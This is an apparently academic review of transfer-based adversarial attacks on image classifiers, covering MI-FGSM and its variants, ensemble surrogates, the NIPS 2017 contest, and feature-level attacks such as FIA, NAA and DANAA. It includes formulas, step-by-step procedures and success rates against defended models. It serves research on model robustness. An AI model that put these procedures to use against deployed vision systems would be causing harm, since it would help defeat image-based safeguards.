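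They also varied the number of iterations from one to ten. With one iteration, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical. With more iterations, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This fits the idea that I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate and that momentum reduces the overfitting.

That result doesn't hold for every number of iterations. When Zheng and colleagues ran momentum attacks for 50 iterations, success was lower than at ten, which they attribute to over-accumulation. With μ = 1, all 50 gradients count equally, so the last one can rarely change the direction of a pixel whose total is already large. Resetting the total to zero every few iterations, or gradually adapting the step size, brought success at 50 iterations close to or above the best ten-iteration results.

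At the start of an attack, the running total contains too few gradients to stabilize the update. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) found that successive gradients pointed in much more similar directions after the first few iterations. It proposes running several iterations with a large step size before the attack, only to build up momentum.

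Dong and colleagues explain MI-FGSM's transferability mainly by the stability of its updates. They measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. They argue that a steadier direction moves the image past small regions where only the surrogate misclassifies it, such as the one Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16.

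The measurement shows that momentum steadies the update, but not that the steadiness causes the better transfer. The method more or less guarantees steadier updates. Two successive running totals share all their terms except the newest, so their signs are bound to agree more often than those of two separate gradients. In the three-pixel example, the cosine between the first and second steps is 1 for MI-FGSM and 1/3 for I-FGSM.

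Somewhat better evidence comes from an attack that stabilizes the gradients differently. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) combines gradients from several transformed copies of the image within one iteration, rather than across iterations. Its gradients were also more stable than I-FGSM's, and using both kinds of momentum together gave the most stable gradients and improved transfer further. But transforming the image changes more than stability, so this doesn't isolate the cause either.

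Dong and colleagues offer an alternative explanation. Steadier updates increase the L2 norm of the perturbation, and that alone may help. Both methods have the same limit of 16 per pixel value, but I-FGSM uses less of it because its steps partly cancel, so comparing the methods at the same ε does not hold the overall amount of change constant. In the three-pixel example, the perturbation has a length of 4.5 with I-FGSM and 5.5 with MI-FGSM.

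Perturbation length can't fully explain how well MI-FGSM transfers. FGSM's perturbation is about as long as the budget allows, but it fooled Inception-v4 only 28.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Length may still explain part of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM, since both attacks fit the surrogate well.

The paper's other experiments don't settle the matter. One raised ε from 1 to 40 with a fixed step size of 1, and MI-FGSM's success on ResNet-152 grew faster than that of the other two methods. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller ε, but the L2 norms still differ at each value of ε. Another experiment limited the L2 norm directly and replaced the sign in step 3 with the running total divided by its own L2 norm. The momentum version fooled Inception-v4 67.6% of the time, compared with 39.9% without momentum. But each step still has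 a fixed length, so ten steps in similar directions produce a longer perturbation than ten steps in varying directions. A cleaner test would rescale both methods' final perturbations to the same L2 norm.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues had already shown that attacking several networks together improves transfer. Dong and colleagues asked how best to combine the networks' outputs, and compared three ways of doing so. Each uses weights wₖ that add up to one:

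- Logits: average the raw scores, l(x) = Σₖ wₖ lₖ(x), then apply softmax and compute the loss once.
- Predictions: average the probabilities, p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x), then compute the loss. Liu and colleagues used this method.
- Loss: compute each network's loss separately and average the losses, J(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(x, y).

Dong and colleagues recommend averaging the logits because, they say, logits preserve more detail about each network's output. A small calculation suggests a more specific reason. Suppose there are two labels and two surrogates with equal weights. Surrogate A's logit for the right label is still 6 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which gives the right label a probability of 99.8%. Surrogate B's logit for the right label is already 2 lower than its logit for the wrong one, which gives the right label a probability of 12%.

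If the attacker averages the losses, each surrogate's margin is weighted in proportion to one minus the probability that the surrogate assigns to the right label. B then counts about 360 times as much as A, although the attack has already fooled B. Averaging the probabilities still gives B about 43 times the influence of A. Averaging the logits gives the two margins equal influence, so the attack continues to target A, which it hasn't yet fooled.

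The researchers attacked three of the four ordinary networks together and tested the resulting examples on the fourth. The table gives success rates on this held-out network.

| Held-out target | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
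| ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging logits beat the alternatives on every held-out network, but it beat averaging predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Adding momentum raised the success rate by 16 to 26 points. Using three surrogates together fooled Inception-v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate.

To attack the three adversarially trained models, Dong and colleagues held out each in turn and attacked the other six networks together for 20 iterations. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out models on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, about twice I-FGSM's rates. Two of the six surrogates had also gone through ensemble adversarial training, but Wang and He's results suggest that the attack doesn't need surrogates so similar to the target. They ran MI-FGSM for ten iterations on only four normally trained networks and fooled the same three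 models on 39.4%, 35.3% and 24.2% of images.

Targeted attacks remained difficult even with six surrogates and a budget of 48, three times the usual. MI-FGSM made held-out ordinary networks return the chosen label on 11.4% to 17.6% of images, and held-out adversarially trained networks on fewer than 1%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Much of MI-FGSM's reputation comes from a public contest at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised in three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers couldn't query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

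The organisers used 5,000 new images that they kept secret until the end. They divided the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a perturbation budget drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. A program had 500 seconds per batch, which limited how many surrogates and iterations an attacker could use. An attack's score was its average success rate over all images and all defences that ran without failing.

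Dong and five colleagues, competing as team TSAIL, won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten iterations with μ = 1 on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. It scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. But the second-placed team scored 77.7%, so the win doesn't show that MI-FGSM was much better than the other teams' methods.

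The ranking also depended on averaging results across defences. Against the defence that resisted it best, TSAIL's attack succeeded on 13.6% of images, while the second-placed attack succeeded on at least 34.1% against every defence. The organisers calculated these worst-case scores after the contest and didn't use them for the ranking. An attacker facing one unknown, well-defended system might reasonably have preferred the second-placed attack.

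The targeted entry won with 40.2%, against 36.9% for second place, but this is weak evidence that targeted attacks transfer between models. TSAIL reported seeing no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked a handful of public networks that other teams were likely to use. A defence built on one of these networks was close to a white-box target. The untargeted entry probably also benefited from overlap between its surrogates and the defences, since the organisers' strongest baseline defence was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and the surrogates included a model of that kind.

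The targeted entry also modified the standard update. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the running total to the nearest whole number and limited the result to between −2 and 2. Each step could therefore leave a pixel value unchanged or change it by α or 2α in either direction, whereas the sign function nearly always changes it by α.

### Later changes to the update

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, changed where the attacker computes the gradient. Their method, NI-FGSM, first moves the image provisionally along the existing total, to

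xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

and computes the new gradient there. The rest of the iteration is the same as in MI-FGSM. The gradient at the provisional point can correct the course before the image actually moves. In Wang and He's tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM. On the strongest adversarially trained model, the two scored 6.0% and 6.2%, so looking ahead brought no benefit there.

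Taken literally, the NI-FGSM formula gives a provisional move so small that it could hardly change the gradient. The absolute values in an L1-normalised gradient sum to 1 across 268,203 entries, so even late in the attack the move averages less than 0.0001 on the scale of 0 to 255. The gains presumably come from code that divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum. This choice makes no difference to MI-FGSM, because the sign removes any constant factor, but it is worth checking when implementing NI-FGSM from the printed formula.

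Wang and He's own method, variance tuning, looks at the surroundings of the image. At each iteration, the attacker takes N = 20 random copies of the image, with each pixel value shifted by up to 24 in either direction, and computes

v = (average gradient over the copies) − (gradient at the image itself)

The attacker adds this v to the gradient of the next iteration before normalising it. The authors call v the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. Adding v shifts the update towards the average gradient over neighbouring images, which is less affected by local quirks of the surrogate than the gradient at a single image.

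Adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and on the strongest adversarially trained model from 6.2% to 17.5%. It requires 21 gradient calculations per step instead of one. This matters little to someone preparing a few images offline, but it means that the two methods' success rates come from attacks using unequal amounts of computation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also averages several gradients per step, but samples points along the direction of the previous gradient instead of at random.

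A more recent proposal questions the sign function, which all these methods keep. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that updates based on the sign can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. They also object that setting α = ε/T ties every step to the planned number of iterations, so an attacker who wants to try a different number has to start again. Their method, AdaMI, divides each entry of the running total by the square root of a moving average of its past squares:

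vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²
xₜ₊₁ = project( xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ) )

Here β controls how quickly old values fade, δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the projection keeps the image within the budget. Once the average has settled, a pixel whose total stays about the same size moves by about αₜ, as it would under the sign function, while one whose total has recently shrunk towards zero moves less.

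Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate on convex problems, but the loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't apply to the actual attack. A transfer attacker also doesn't need to converge to the maximum of the surrogate's loss, since I-FGSM already fools the surrogate nearly every time. The case for AdaMI therefore depends on experiments, in which Tao and colleagues report better transfer across different architectures. Such results need independent checks, because when Wang and colleagues ran the main gradient-based attacks under one protocol in 2026, several methods published after variance tuning scored below it.

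## NAA: attacking the internal features that support the right answer

MI-FGSM changes how the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients, but those gradients still come from the cross-entropy loss at the network's output. A feature-level attack replaces that loss with a quantity measured inside the network. Each layer of an image classifier turns its input into a stack of grids of numbers, called feature maps. Most papers on these attacks treat each number as the activation of one neuron. The activation is large when the pattern the neuron detects is present at that position.

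These attacks assume that different networks detect many of the same patterns, even if they combine them differently into final scores.

### Which neurons to attack

Write hⱼ(x) for the activation of neuron j in the chosen layer when the network sees image x. The neural representation distortion method, NRDM, pushes the layer's activations as far as possible from their original values. The attacker maximises

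‖h(x_adv) − h(x)‖₂

Zhang and colleagues object that NRDM treats every neuron as equally important and doesn't account for the direction of the change. An attacker wants to weaken the neurons that support the right label and strengthen those that count against it, but NRDM rewards any large change.

The feature disruptive attack (FDA) gives the change in activations a direction. It suppresses activations above the average across channels (the individual grids in the stack) at the same position and raises those below it. Zhang and colleagues object that FDA treats all neurons on the same side of the average alike. The average is also a poor guide to whether a neuron supports the right label, since a strongly active neuron may count against it. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) switched off individual filters in an ImageNet network and measured the drop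 in the predicted label's score. The correlation between a filter's activation and that drop was only 0.07.

The strongest earlier method was the feature importance-aware attack, FIA, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, based on gradients. The attacker makes 30 copies of the image and blacks out a random 30% of the pixels in each. For each copy, the attacker computes how the right label's logit responds to every neuron in the layer. The average over the copies, scaled to unit length, gives each neuron a weight wⱼ, and the attack minimises

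Σⱼ wⱼ · hⱼ(x_adv)

This lowers the activations of neurons with positive weights and raises those of neurons with negative weights. The researchers reasoned that masking disturbs fine detail but leaves the object recognisable, so gradients related to the object remain after averaging, while those specific to the surrogate tend to cancel out. In their tests, the averaged weights worked much better than weights from the unaltered image alone, and better than using no weights.

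### Why a gradient can miss an important neuron

Zhang and colleagues argue that FIA's weights suffer from saturation, which occurs when the output depends on an input but no longer responds to small changes in it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that relies on it would assign x no effect, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

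The same thing happens in a classifier that is already confident. If several neurons each provide enough evidence for "dog", slightly weakening any one of them barely changes the score, so all of them may have small gradients.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the use of gradients computed on the original image. This criticism fits the weaker variant in Wang, Guo and colleagues' comparison better than it fits FIA itself, which averages gradients over masked copies of the image. Masking may still leave most copies in the flat region, because a network can often recognise an object with 30% of the pixels missing, but neither paper measured this.

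### Dividing the output among the neurons

NAA starts from integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for saturation. Let F(x) be the surrogate's output for the right label and x′ an all-black image. The attacker brightens the picture gradually from black to the original photograph, so that at position s, between 0 and 1, the image is

xₛ = x′ + s · (x − x′)

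Adding up the effect of every pixel along this path gives

A = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(xₛ) ds = F(x) − F(x′)

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, so the pixels' contributions add up to the total change in the output. This property is called completeness. If the output for a black image is close to zero, A is approximately F(x). In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the change of 2 in x gives x a contribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

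To divide the same total among the neurons of one layer, Dhamdhere and colleagues used the chain rule. A pixel affects the output only through the neurons in that layer, so

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Keeping only the part that passes through neuron j gives its contribution, which they call conductance:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) ds

Completeness still holds, since the contributions of all the neurons in the layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

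Some evidence suggests that conductance identifies the neurons that matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues used it to choose filters, then trained simple classifiers on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifiers averaged 68.9% accuracy over four sets of labels, compared with 56.9% for filters chosen by gradient times activation and 46.5% for filters chosen by activation. In a test that switched filters off, gradient times activation did better than conductance, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider that comparison biased, because switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

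### The zero-covariance assumption

Calculating conductance directly from the formula takes a lot of computation. Backpropagation efficiently finds the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs, but ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ requires a separate gradient for every neuron, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) also notes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes nearly a million gradient operations for each point on the path.

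They avoid this by splitting the formula into two factors. The first, a(s) = ∂F/∂hⱼ, is how strongly the output responds to the neuron at position s. The second, b(s) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, is how fast the neuron's activation is changing as the picture brightens. The neuron's contribution is the average of their product over the path, and for any two quantities

average of a·b = (average of a) · (average of b) + covariance of a and b

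Zhang and colleagues assume that the covariance is zero. The average of b is then the neuron's total change in activation between the black image and the photograph, hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′). They call the average of a the integrated attention, IAⱼ. This leaves

Aⱼ ≈ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)) · IAⱼ

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The pixel contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Exact |
| The output for a black image is near zero | Approximation that the attacker can check |
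| The chain rule divides the total among neurons | Exact |
| A sum over 30 images replaces the integral | Numerical approximation that improves with more images |
| The two factors have zero covariance | Assumption |
| The average of b equals the change in activation | Exact for the integral |

The factors a and b can easily vary together, because both change as the same picture gets brighter. NAA treats their covariance as zero on the grounds that a depends on the layers after the chosen one, b depends on the layers before it, and these two parts of a network are independent. Suppose the output responds to a neuron at a rate of 0.8 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, when it has saturated. If the neuron's activation stays at 0 during the first half and rises to 1 in the second, its true contribution is zero, but the simplified formula gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With such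 errors, the approximate contributions no longer have to add up to the network's output, so NAA loses the completeness that motivated the derivation.

The assumption isn't necessary to save computation either. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had shown that b is simply the rate of change of the activation, which the attacker can read off at successive points:

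Aⱼ ≈ Σₘ ∂F/∂hⱼ(xₘ) · (hⱼ(xₘ) − hⱼ(xₘ₋₁))

Each point on the path needs one backward pass for the whole layer, as in NAA. The sum over the points approaches the true conductance as their number grows, with no assumption about covariance.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the assumption helps transfer. A target may resemble the surrogate in its early layers but differ in its later ones, so an attack that accounts for how the surrogate's two parts work together could overfit to that combination. This is plausible, but they thought the exact version required too much computation, so they didn't compare the two versions. They cite the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but that result can't separate the effect of the assumption from the effects of the rest of the attack.

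### The attack step by step

The attacker first makes 30 copies of the clean photograph at evenly spaced brightnesses, from one thirtieth to full. The attacker then runs each copy through the surrogate and computes the gradient of F with respect to the neurons in the chosen layer. The average of these 30 gradients is the integrated attention, which the attacker computes once and keeps fixed.

The attack then runs for ten iterations:

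1. Feed the current image xₜ to the surrogate and read the activations hⱼ(xₜ).
2. Compute the weighted sum Σⱼ (hⱼ(xₜ) − hⱼ(x′)) · IAⱼ.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels and take a step against it, with MI-FGSM as the optimiser.

A layer with two neurons shows the effect. Suppose their activations differ from those for the black image by 2.0 and 1.0, and their integrated attention is 0.5 and −0.3. The first neuron supports the right label and the second counts against it. The sum is

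2.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × (−0.3) = 0.7

If the attack moves the differences to 0.8 and 1.9, the sum becomes

0.8 × 0.5 + 1.9 × (−0.3) = −0.17

The supporting neuron is now weaker and the opposing one stronger. Under NRDM, this change would count as a distortion of 1.5, the length of the move (−1.2, +0.9). The opposite move would get the same score, even though it takes the differences to 3.2 and 0.1 and raises the sum to 1.57, strengthening the evidence for the right label.

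A negative sum doesn't guarantee that the surrogate gives a wrong answer. The weights describe how the network responded along the path to the clean image, and its response may change as the attack alters the features.

The formula also shows how close NAA is to FIA. The activations for the black image are constant during the attack, so they have no effect on the gradient in step 3. The attacker effectively minimises Σⱼ IAⱼ · hⱼ(xₜ), which is FIA's objective with different weights. Both attacks average gradients over 30 copies and use the same optimiser. In their standard forms, the main difference is that FIA masks the copies and NAA dims them. They may also take gradients of different outputs, since FIA uses the logit, while Zhang and colleagues describe F only as the model's output.

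Dimming doesn't fully solve the saturation problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that Inception-v3's score for the right label completed 90% of its rise within the first 28% of the path, on average over 2,500 images. The gradients from the remaining 72% were individually smaller, but together they contributed about 2.5 times as much to the integrated gradients as those from the first 28%, measured by L2 norm. By that estimate, only about eight of NAA's 30 copies lie where the output is still rising substantially. The experiment concerned pixels, and neurons in a middle layer may behave differently, but it suggests a variation of NAA that averages only over the darker copies.

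### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and the standard settings. The table gives the success rates of adversarial examples made on Inception-v3. The last five rows cover adversarially trained models, including the three that Dong and colleagues used to test MI-FGSM.

| Tested model | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 100.0% | 90.9% | 81.3% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
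| Inception-v4 | 41.1% | 61.3% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.9% | 53.9% | 36.0% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 35.4% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Inception-v3, adv | 22.9% | 26.6% | 19.3% | 53.3% | 61.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adv | 19.3% | 18.7% | 12.2% | 50.8% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3, ens3 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 36.1% | 50.5% |
| Inception-v3, ens4 | 16.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
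| Inception-ResNet-v2, ens | 8.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 20.0% | 31.5% |

NAA more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on every network except the surrogate, where it did slightly worse. Since NAA uses MI-FGSM's update rule, the gain comes from its different objective. FDA also attacks features, but it did little better than MI-FGSM on the ordinary targets and worse on the adversarially trained ones, so attacking features isn't enough by itself.

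FIA had already achieved most of the improvement over MI-FGSM. The average success rate on the three ordinary target models was 37.9% with MI-FGSM, 78.0% with FIA and 81.5% with NAA. NAA's advantage over FIA was larger on the adversarially trained models, where it averaged 12 percentage points.

That advantage is probably an overestimate. In *DANAA*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reran both attacks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, using 15 iterations instead of ten. NAA was still better on every network, including the surrogate, but its average lead on the five adversarially trained models was only 5.6 points. FIA's masking rate may be one reason. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend masking 30% of the pixels to attack ordinary models but only 10% to attack defended ones. Their success rates on the same five models were higher than those Zhang and colleagues report for FIA.

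The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice between FIA and NAA. Wang, Guo and colleagues raised FIA's success rate on the adversarially trained models from 23.5–54.9% to 70.8–87.8% by making the examples on VGG-16 instead of Inception-v3. Zhang and colleagues did not include VGG-16 among their four surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks on seven more defences, combining each attack with two other techniques: DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, and PIM, which spreads part of the perturbation over neighbouring pixels. NAA's success rate averaged 57.9%, compared with 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for MI-FGSM.

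That average covers results from 40.4% against randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, to 83.2% against a defence that compresses the image first. On one of the adversarially trained models, all five attacks scored between 41.5% and 46.8%, even FDA, which averaged only 30.6% over the seven defences. The scores may be so close because this model misclassifies many of the images even without an attack. If so, part of the 57.9% isn't due to NAA.

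### Layers, samples and weights

Zhang and colleagues varied the attack's main settings, including the layer it targets, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Attacks on middle layers transferred best to other networks, although attacks on deep layers worked best on the surrogate itself.

Wang, Guo and colleagues had found the same pattern with FIA on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Their explanation is that early layers build basic features, such as edges and textures, before the network starts to separate the classes, so disrupting these features affects the label only indirectly. Deep layers separate the classes well, but in a way that suits one particular network, so an attack on them tends to overfit. Middle layers already separate the classes to some extent and depend less on the architecture.

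"Middle" is a loose description, since on Inception-v3 both FIA and NAA attack Mixed_5b, the first of the network's eleven Inception blocks. There is no rule for finding the best layer in a new surrogate. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few candidates for each network and chose among them by experiment. A real attacker would have to make this choice using other models as stand-ins for the target, and might not find the best layer for it.

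Using more images on the path (a larger n) improved transfer but took more computation, so Zhang and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise. An NAA attack therefore needs 40 gradient calculations, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. FIA also needs 40.

The researchers also tested whether supporting and opposing neurons should count equally. For this they used a more general objective:

WA = Σ f₊(Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ ≥ 0, minus γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ < 0

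The factor γ sets the importance of the opposing neurons, and the functions f₊ and f₋ can emphasise large or small contributions. Attack success rose as γ increased to 1 and fell beyond it. Using linear functions for both groups worked better than any other combination of logarithmic, square-root, linear, square and exponential functions. With γ = 1 and linear functions, WA is the plain sum of all contributions.

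Zhang and colleagues conclude that positive and negative contributions are equally important. A simpler explanation for the result is that the plain sum estimates the surrogate's output for the right label, and any other weighting makes the estimate less accurate. The result also means that in the best version of NAA, the activation differences have no effect on the gradient, and only the integrated attention guides the attack. Dhamdhere and colleagues had criticised this quantity, under the name "internal influence", as a measure of a neuron's importance because it can have the wrong sign when a neuron's activation has decreased. But this isn't a problem for an attacker, because the gradient's sign correctly indicates whether to raise or lower the neuron's activation.

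### DANAA and later feature attacks

Jin and colleagues kept the zero-covariance assumption but changed the path. Their double adversarial neuron attribution attack, DANAA, starts from the photograph instead of a black image. At each point on the path, it moves every pixel value by a small signed-gradient step and adds random noise. It then uses the average gradient over these altered images as the weights for the attack.

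In tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DANAA fooled the three ordinary targets 86.8%, 84.8% and 80.3% of the time, compared with 83.0%, 80.6% and 74.7% for NAA. On the adversarially trained models, DANAA's success rate was on average 6.2 percentage points higher than NAA's.

The theory behind the new path is less convincing than the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the total contribution along a path depends only on its endpoints, while how that total is divided among the features depends on the route. DANAA changes both the endpoints and the route. Its path runs from the photograph to an altered version of it, so the total is the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Jin and colleagues treat this difference as approximately equal to the output for the altered image, which would require the output for the original photograph to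 be near zero.

The adversarial part of the path may also matter less than the name suggests. The signed step size is 0.0025, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If both are on the same scale, as the printed formula implies, the noise is typically about a hundred times larger than the step, and the path is mostly random. The researchers varied the noise only between 0.2 and 0.4, so they didn't establish how much the signed steps contribute.

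FIA, NAA and DANAA all produce their weights by averaging gradients over altered copies of the image, and much of their success may come from this averaging. Results from RPA, a related attack, support this view. RPA keeps FIA's approach but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RPA fooled Inception-v3 76.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for FIA. DANAA reached 69.9%, while NAA did much worse than in its original paper.

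Other attacks compute the weights at a different time or use them differently. FMAA updates FIA's weights throughout the attack, so they reflect the image as it changes. BFA computes its weights from images produced partway through an ordinary attack on the surrogate, to suppress features that matter mainly to that network. P2FA alters the features directly, several times, and then searches for pixel changes that would produce the altered features. BFA and P2FA had the highest average success rates among the attacks with new objectives in the benchmark.

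*NAT* (2025) identifies a different weakness, in attacks that combine a whole layer into one number. It examined an earlier method that trains a network to generate perturbations that change a layer's features as much as possible. Of the layer's 512 channels, only one changed greatly, and about 83% were largely unaffected. The network could increase the total change without disrupting most of the features. *NAT* therefore trains its perturbations to disrupt individual channels. NAA's objective is also a single sum over the layer, so an attack could lower it by changing only a few heavily weighted neurons. A target that doesn't rely on the same few features would probably resist such an attack.

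## SSA: imitating other models by altering image frequencies

SSA is an input-transformation attack. Attacks of this kind keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but at every iteration they transform a new copy of the current adversarial image, compute a gradient through that copy, and use the gradient to update the untransformed image. NAA also uses altered copies, but it averages gradients over dimmed copies of the photograph only once, before the attack starts. Most earlier input-transformation attacks resized, shifted or dimmed the image, whereas SSA changes the strengths of the frequencies that make it up.

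### Transforming the image instead of the network

Four earlier attacks serve both as SSA's usual competitors and as its usual partners in combined attacks:

- The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size.
- The translation-invariant method (TIM) looks for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. It blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates the average over many shifts with a single gradient calculation.
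- The scale-invariant method (SIM), from Lin and colleagues, averages gradients over copies whose pixel values it has divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. "Scale" here means brightness, not size.
- Admix blends a small portion of a picture from another category into the image but keeps the original label.

Researchers often justify these attacks as "model augmentation". Giving a network a resized photograph produces the same output as giving the original to a slightly different network that does the resizing itself. Attacking an image through several transformations is therefore like attacking several networks, which is known to improve transfer, without having to find or train them. The transformation should leave the loss roughly unchanged, since otherwise the imitated network would be a poor classifier.

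Long and colleagues accepted this reasoning but argued that resizing, shifting and dimming imitate networks that are too similar. Different networks tend to rely on similar regions of a photograph, because the object is in the same place for all of them. The researchers expected networks to differ more in the frequencies they use.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For a single row of n pixel values x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the strength of pattern k is

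cₖ = aₖ · Σᵢ xᵢ · cos( π(2i + 1)k / 2n )

where a₀ = √(1/n) and every other aₖ = √(2/n). With k = 0 the cosine is always 1, so c₀ is proportional to the row's average brightness. As k grows, the wave alternates faster from pixel to pixel. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies describe fine texture, sharp edges and noise.

For a two-dimensional image, the transform works along the rows and the columns. In matrix form it is D(x) = AxAᵀ, where the rows of A hold the cosine waves. SSA applies it to each colour channel separately, and a channel of 299 by 299 pixels becomes 89,401 coefficients. The inverse transform (IDCT) recovers the image exactly. With the scaling factors above, the squares of the coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the pixel values. In ordinary photographs, a few low-frequency coefficients account for most of that sum.

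### Which frequencies a network relies on

To compare networks, Long and colleagues defined the spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss with respect to the frequency coefficients instead of the pixels:

S = ∂J / ∂D(x)

Each entry measures how quickly the loss rises when one coefficient increases. Because the DCT preserves lengths, S is the DCT of the pixel gradient, so for a single image the map contains no information that the pixel gradient lacks. The map becomes more useful when averaged over many images, because a given position always stands for the same frequency, while a given pixel may show a dog in one photograph and the sky in the next. The researchers illustrated this by flipping an image horizontally, which changed the pixel gradient greatly but the spectrum saliency map only a little.

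They then averaged the maps over their test images for Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The four maps look clearly different, but the paper presents them as pictures, without a score for how similar two maps are. It also doesn't compare two training runs of the same architecture, which would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

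Other work supports the claim that networks differ in this respect, but disagrees about the details. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) filtered clean images before classifying them. Removing high frequencies hurt convolutional networks more than vision transformers, while removing low frequencies hurt transformers most. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered the perturbations instead, and found that transformers resisted high-frequency ones better than convolutional networks did. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports a similar split, in which attacks worked through middle and high frequencies against convolutional networks and through low and middle frequencies against transformers.

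It is too simple to say that convolutional networks use high frequencies and transformers use low ones. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) computed small perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the transformer's perturbations were spread over nearly the whole spectrum, while ResNet-50's were concentrated at low frequencies. The studies measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

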